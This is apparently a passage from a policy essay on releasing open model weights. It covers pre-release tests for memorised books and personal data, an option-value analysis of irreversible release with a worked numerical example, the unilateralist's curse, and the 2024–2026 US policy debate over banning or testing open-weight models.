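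Thinking Machines' account of its assessment also mentions no testing for memorised books or personal details, either among its three areas of internal testing or in the four outside organisations' assignments. Yet the company trained its models partly on material from the open internet, according to a statement that Willison quotes.

A developer is well placed to run such a test because it can search its training data for addresses and passages from books. It can then test the model on each one, with output filters off, using the method Cooper, Lemley and colleagues used on 50 books. Testing versions saved during training would be even better, because the developer could remove a troublesome source before paying for the rest of the run.

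Outside objections would protect private individuals less than organised copyright holders. A society such as GEMA could test songs on behalf of thousands of members. Claire, the teacher in Lyon, would probably not know that a hosted stage had begun, let alone discover within a week that the model could reveal her address. A developer could let people object privately months earlier, while it was still collecting training data, and search that data for the names they sent.

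An author who found that a model had memorised her book could seek an injunction before the weights were released, but she would need to act very fast. The prospect of such a lawsuit also gives developers a reason not to test for memorised books, because the results could become evidence against them. A rule requiring these tests before release would take that choice away, and developers would have to run them early enough to leave time for retraining.

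## How should irreversibility affect the decision to release?

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw them later, when it may know more about the model. This is a good reason to wait if the delay would probably reveal a serious danger in time to avoid it, but a poor reason if nobody would learn anything. Hosting the model in the meantime gives people some of the benefit and leaves the developer free to publish the weights later, so it is often better than publishing at once or not offering the model at all.

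### Option value

An investor may pay for land with gold under it even when mining the gold would cost too much. The owner can dig if mining becomes cheaper and leave the gold alone otherwise. Part of the land's price is option value, the value of keeping a choice open while learning more.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) applied this idea to irreversible decisions. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) recounts Arrow and Fisher's example of a redwood forest that the authorities can either preserve or open to logging. If they preserve the forest this year, they can still allow logging next year, but they can't preserve it once it has been cut down. Authorities that don't yet know what the forest is worth should therefore count the loss of that choice against logging. *Option Values in the Economics of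 Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) developed the idea in the same year.

Sunstein quotes three conditions from a later paper by Fisher. The costs and benefits must be uncertain, waiting must offer a chance of reducing that uncertainty, and at least one of the choices must be irreversible. Publishing the weights of a capable new model meets the first and last conditions. Whether it meets the second depends on what the developer does while waiting. OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if it can't resolve the uncertainty.

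Option value doesn't rule out irreversible actions. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes the 1974 paper's view that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits" of an action, which people should then weigh against its costs as usual. It also describes a common mistake, in which an analyst replaces the uncertain future with its average and compares the choices using that, forgetting that a later decision could use better information. This always understates the advantage of holding back.

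### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to compare the developer's choices. Suppose that publishing a model brings benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that the model proves dangerous in the second period, in which case it causes a loss of 150 and brings no benefit in that period. Waiting one period reveals whether the model is dangerous. The developer could instead host the model during the first period, which would reveal just as much, do no harm and bring benefits worth 6.

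| Choice | First period | Second period if safe (90%) | Second period if dangerous (10%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | 10 | −150 | 4 |
| Wait, then release if safe | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Host first, then release if safe | 6 | 10 | 0 | 15 |

Releasing now is worth 10 + 9 − 15 = 4, so a developer that asked only whether the benefits exceeded the expected harm would publish the model. But waiting is worth 9, because the developer loses the first period's benefit and avoids the whole risk. By the OECD's measure, the option value is the difference between the value of waiting and that of the best choice if the developer had to decide permanently now, which is 9 − 4 = 5. Hosting first is worth 6 + 9 = 15.

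All three totals include the same 9 from the second period, so it doesn't affect the comparison. What matters is whether the benefit lost through delay is larger than the expected harm that the delay avoids. Let b be that lost benefit, p the probability that the model is dangerous, s the probability that the delay would reveal a danger if there were one, and L the loss. If the developer would publish after finding nothing wrong, releasing now is better when

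b > p × s × L.

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 1 × 150 = 15. A developer loses 10 by waiting and 4 by hosting the model, so either option is better than releasing now.

The result is sensitive to p, the probability of danger. Releasing now would beat waiting if p were below about 6.7%, and would also beat hosting first if p were below about 2.7%. Nobody can estimate p that precisely for a new model. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary factors, such as the forests' value to the rest of the world. A developer may likewise gain more by improving its estimate of p or L than by refining its theory of when to wait.

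### When the assumptions fail

Real tests miss some dangers. If they catch fewer than two thirds of dangerous models, releasing now is better than waiting. If they catch none, a release in the second period is worth 9 − 15 = −6, so a developer that waited should not release the model and ends up with nothing. Hosting the model for the first period is still worth 6, more than the 4 from releasing now.

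How quickly a developer can assess a risk depends on the type of harm. It can test within days whether the model has memorised addresses or passages from books. It can find out over several months whether defenders have fixed the software flaws that the model can exploit. Uncertainty about biological weapons may last for years, because nobody can responsibly run the experiment that would settle the question. Delaying release by a week to test for memorisation is therefore well worthwhile, but the same delay may reveal little about biological risk.

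Sometimes people can learn something only by taking an irreversible step. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the Californian coast, where a company must drill to find out whether there is enough to sell. This strengthens the case for some development, though a few exploratory wells may be enough. A developer faces a similar problem in learning what strangers will build from a model. It can get part of the answer by publishing a smaller version first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or by watching what people do with a comparable model that someone else has published. But its own staff can test the effects of fine-tuning without publishing anything.

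Hosted access can also do harm. If its expected harm were more than 6, hosting first would be worse than waiting, and if it were more than 11, hosting first would also be worse than releasing now. But a model that did so much harm when hosted would probably do more after publication, because people who have the weights can do most of what hosted users can, with less supervision. The example also leaves out any harm in the first period after publication, which makes immediate release look better than it is.

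### If someone else may release first

Now suppose another developer publishes an equivalent model with probability q. If the model is dangerous, that release causes the loss of 150 whatever the first developer does. Delay then avoids the harm only if the other developer also holds back, so the expected harm it avoids falls from 15 to 15 × (1 − q). Waiting is worth 9 − 15q and hosting first is worth 15 − 15q, while releasing now is still worth 4. Releasing now therefore beats waiting when q exceeds 1/3, and beats hosting first when q exceeds 11/15 (about 0.73).

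Two modest doubts can together rule out waiting. If tests catch 80% of dangerous models and q is 0.3, the expected harm avoided is 15 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 8.4, which is less than the 10 lost by waiting but more than the 4 lost by hosting first.

These thresholds include the harm from the other developer's model but not the benefits. If the two models are perfect substitutes, the public gets the same benefits from either, so if the other developer publishes, the first developer's choice makes no difference to the public. If the other developer holds back, waiting is better than releasing now, as before. Waiting or hosting first is therefore better for the public than releasing now at any q below 1. Real models are never perfect substitutes, and a company may lose customers by coming second. But that loss falls mainly on the company, so "someone else will do it anyway" is a weaker reason to release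 from the public's point of view than from the shareholders'.

The risk of a mistaken release also grows with the number of developers who can make one. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem as the unilateralist's curse. Several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each estimates its value with some error. If they all act on their own estimates, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Suppose that ten developers hold similar models that are too dangerous to publish, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The chance would be lower if the developers relied on the same tests, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

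Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that when each member of a group can act alone, members should share their evidence or defer to the group, even when their own judgment favours acting. A developer that finds its competitors withholding their weights should ask what they know. Competitors may not want to share this information, but an outside body that tests all their models could compare the results. Giving every developer a veto would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic one would then decide.

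The curse gets worse when developers fear coming second. If nine other developers each have a 5% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is about 37%. This is just above the threshold of 1/3, so a developer that applied it would release its model instead of waiting. If the other nine reasoned the same way, all ten would publish, even though each was originally 95% likely to hold back.

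### What holding back can cost

Sunstein warns that irreversible losses can follow from either choice in a decision. Cutting greenhouse gases, for example, might lead a country to rely more on nuclear power, which carries lasting risks of its own, and nobody can recover the money spent on the cuts. In one sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs in only one direction, so Sunstein thinks the size of a permanent loss has to matter too. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but doesn't justify special precautions.

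A developer that withholds its weights can still publish them later, as Tse and colleagues point out, but people can't recover the time they spent without them. The delay can postpone research that needs the weights and would have made other models safer, unless the developer lets researchers do it on its own computers. If the developer eventually deletes the model without publishing it, nobody can ever do the remaining research.

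Dependence on a few companies can also become hard to undo. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers and public agencies must rent their most important tools from a handful of firms and can't inspect or adapt them. The longer a hospital builds its systems around one hosted model, the more it costs to switch to another. A three-month delay in releasing open models would hardly affect this dependence, but a permanent rule keeping them well behind closed models might.

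Withholding weights can also weaken defence against attacks, and a company whose customer records are stolen can't undo the theft. The attack on Hugging Face is a reason to have some capable open model available, but not to publish every new one immediately.

In the worked example, all these losses belong in b. If delay did lasting damage worth another 5, waiting would be no better than releasing now. Hosting first would still be the best choice unless such damage worth 11 or more remained despite it.

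Sunstein describes a second meaning of irreversibility, the loss of something unique, such as a species. People who object to losing a species mean more than that it is worth a lot of money. The example puts every gain and loss on a single scale, which is reasonable for lost book sales but less so for the death of a woman whose attacker found her address in an old copy of a model. A developer should consider harms like her death separately, so that many small conveniences don't automatically outweigh them.

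### Monitor, ban or test?

In July 2024 NTIA advised the US government to monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out in future, so it recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act on it. If the government learns through monitoring that a published model is dangerous, it can restrict the release of later models but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

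The Biden administration then exempted published weights from its export rule, and the Trump administration encouraged open-weight models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. CAISI has done some of the monitoring by testing models such as GLM-5.2. But in July 2026 the administration was considering a ban on leading Chinese models, according to an Axios report cited in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

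On July 24, companies including Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face published an open letter against prohibiting open weights. The copy on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 signatories by August 3, including OpenAI and Google. The signatories concede that developers can't control weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that open models widen access, strengthen competition and give defenders abilities comparable to the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Many of the signatories also have a commercial interest in open models, because they sell chips, hosting or services built on them.

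The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". *AI Frontiers* similarly favours permitting powerful open models by default and restricting them only when there is confident evidence of a risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. It points out that DNA suppliers, banks and security companies can prevent harm too, not only model developers. These rules suit harms that build up gradually, but they work badly when one copy could cause a disaster, because the confident evidence may come from the disaster itself. *AI Frontiers* judged in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but the tests of GLM-5.3 have since made that judgment hard to defend for cyberattacks.

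Anthropic did not sign the letter, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a ban in a reply on the company's website. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese weights would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping attackers, who are seldom legitimate businesses. He would instead require every model above a certain level of capability, open or closed, to be tested for safety before release. Whether open models add risk is, in his words, "something that should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

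Amodei disagrees with the signatories about defence. He thinks that in biology a capable model might quickly help attackers, while defenders would need years even in the best case. The evidence on how slowly biological defences improve supports him, but the attack on Hugging Face supports the signatories' claim that defenders sometimes need weights of their own. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the debate. The law firm Mishcon de Reya objects to Amodei's position on China, arguing that opposing a capability only when the wrong state has it may be sound American policy but is not a safety argument. This objection applies less to the call for tests, because the tests would cover American models too.

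David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump White House on AI, objected that a testing agency would "create long queues" and handicap the United States against China, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. A government could shorten the queues by testing only the few most capable models. It could also let developers host an open-weight model under supervision during the tests. The objection about China is more serious. Amodei accepts that the tests would have to be global to work, and hopes that China would cooperate at least on biological weapons, out of self-interest.

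At least one leading Chinese developer has accepted in principle that some models should stay unpublished. The November 2026 framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.AI sorts models into three zones. A developer may publish a model in the green zone if the risk is broadly acceptable even with its safeguards removed. The developer should use staged release, hosted access or downloads for approved users for a model in the yellow zone, and suspend the release of a model in the red zone.

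The developer chooses a zone by considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after fine-tuning, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model crosses a threshold when the combined risk from the first three factors exceeds what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues set lower risk thresholds for open models than for hosted ones, so an ability that is tolerable behind a host's safeguards may be too dangerous to publish. They also advise developers to check whether small increases in risk over several releases have added up. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can't suspend it, so any response must come from hosts, defenders and others.

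The zones are clearer than the borders between them. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgment instead of a separate test for each factor, and two developers could reach different judgments about the same model. Their lists of misuse and accident risks also leave out personal data and books that a model has memorised.

*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, criticises the lack of a shared standard. OpenAI tested what attackers could do with gpt-oss before publishing it, but within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. The paper proposes a middle course that combines stronger safeguards, better-prepared societies and release conditions that become stricter as models become more capable. Some weights might go only to verified users,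 though the LLaMA leak shows how easily that can fail.

Amodei and *AI Frontiers* disagree less than the dispute over a ban suggests. *AI Frontiers* would accept requiring developers to get outside tests before release, share the results with bodies such as CAISI, and document the reasons for their decision. The harder disagreement is about what happens after a bad result. Under the *AI Frontiers* proposal, a developer could apparently still release the model if it explained why. Amodei does not specify which results should stop a release, or who would decide.

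Option value is a reason to give someone outside the company the power to stop a release before it happens, because that power is of little use afterwards. It is also a reason to limit the power to the few models that could cause great harm and for which testing can reveal something useful. For most open-weight models, the expected harm avoided is too small to justify making everyone wait.

### Questions to answer before release

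A developer should be able to answer the following questions before it publishes a model's weights.

1. With all filters off, which private details and which passages from books can someone extract from the model? While the developer still holds every copy, it can remove the source and retrain, or get the author's permission.
2. What could a skilled team make the model do after fine-tuning it and giving it better tools? The developer should compare the answer with what existing models can do, and with what open models could do a year ago, so that a series of small steps doesn't go unnoticed.
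3. Could one surviving copy cause serious harm, and could money repair it?
4. What would another month of testing or hosted access reveal, and which results would stop the release? The developer should write these down before the tests begin, because it will be tempted to explain away a bad result once customers expect the weights.
5. How much of the benefit could hosted access provide, and who would go without? Hospitals that can't send records to a host may need the weights, though perhaps of a smaller model.
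6. What evidence is there that someone else is about to publish an equivalent model, and would that model bring the public the same benefits?
7. After release, how will the developer handle erasure requests, copyright claims and reports of danger? It may need to keep its training data, a list of known recipients, a channel for announcing corrections and enough money or insurance to pay claims.

The developer should start answering the first two questions during training, when it can still easily act on the answers. If it has not answered them by the planned release date, it can host the model instead of releasing the weights until it has, provided that hosting is safe.
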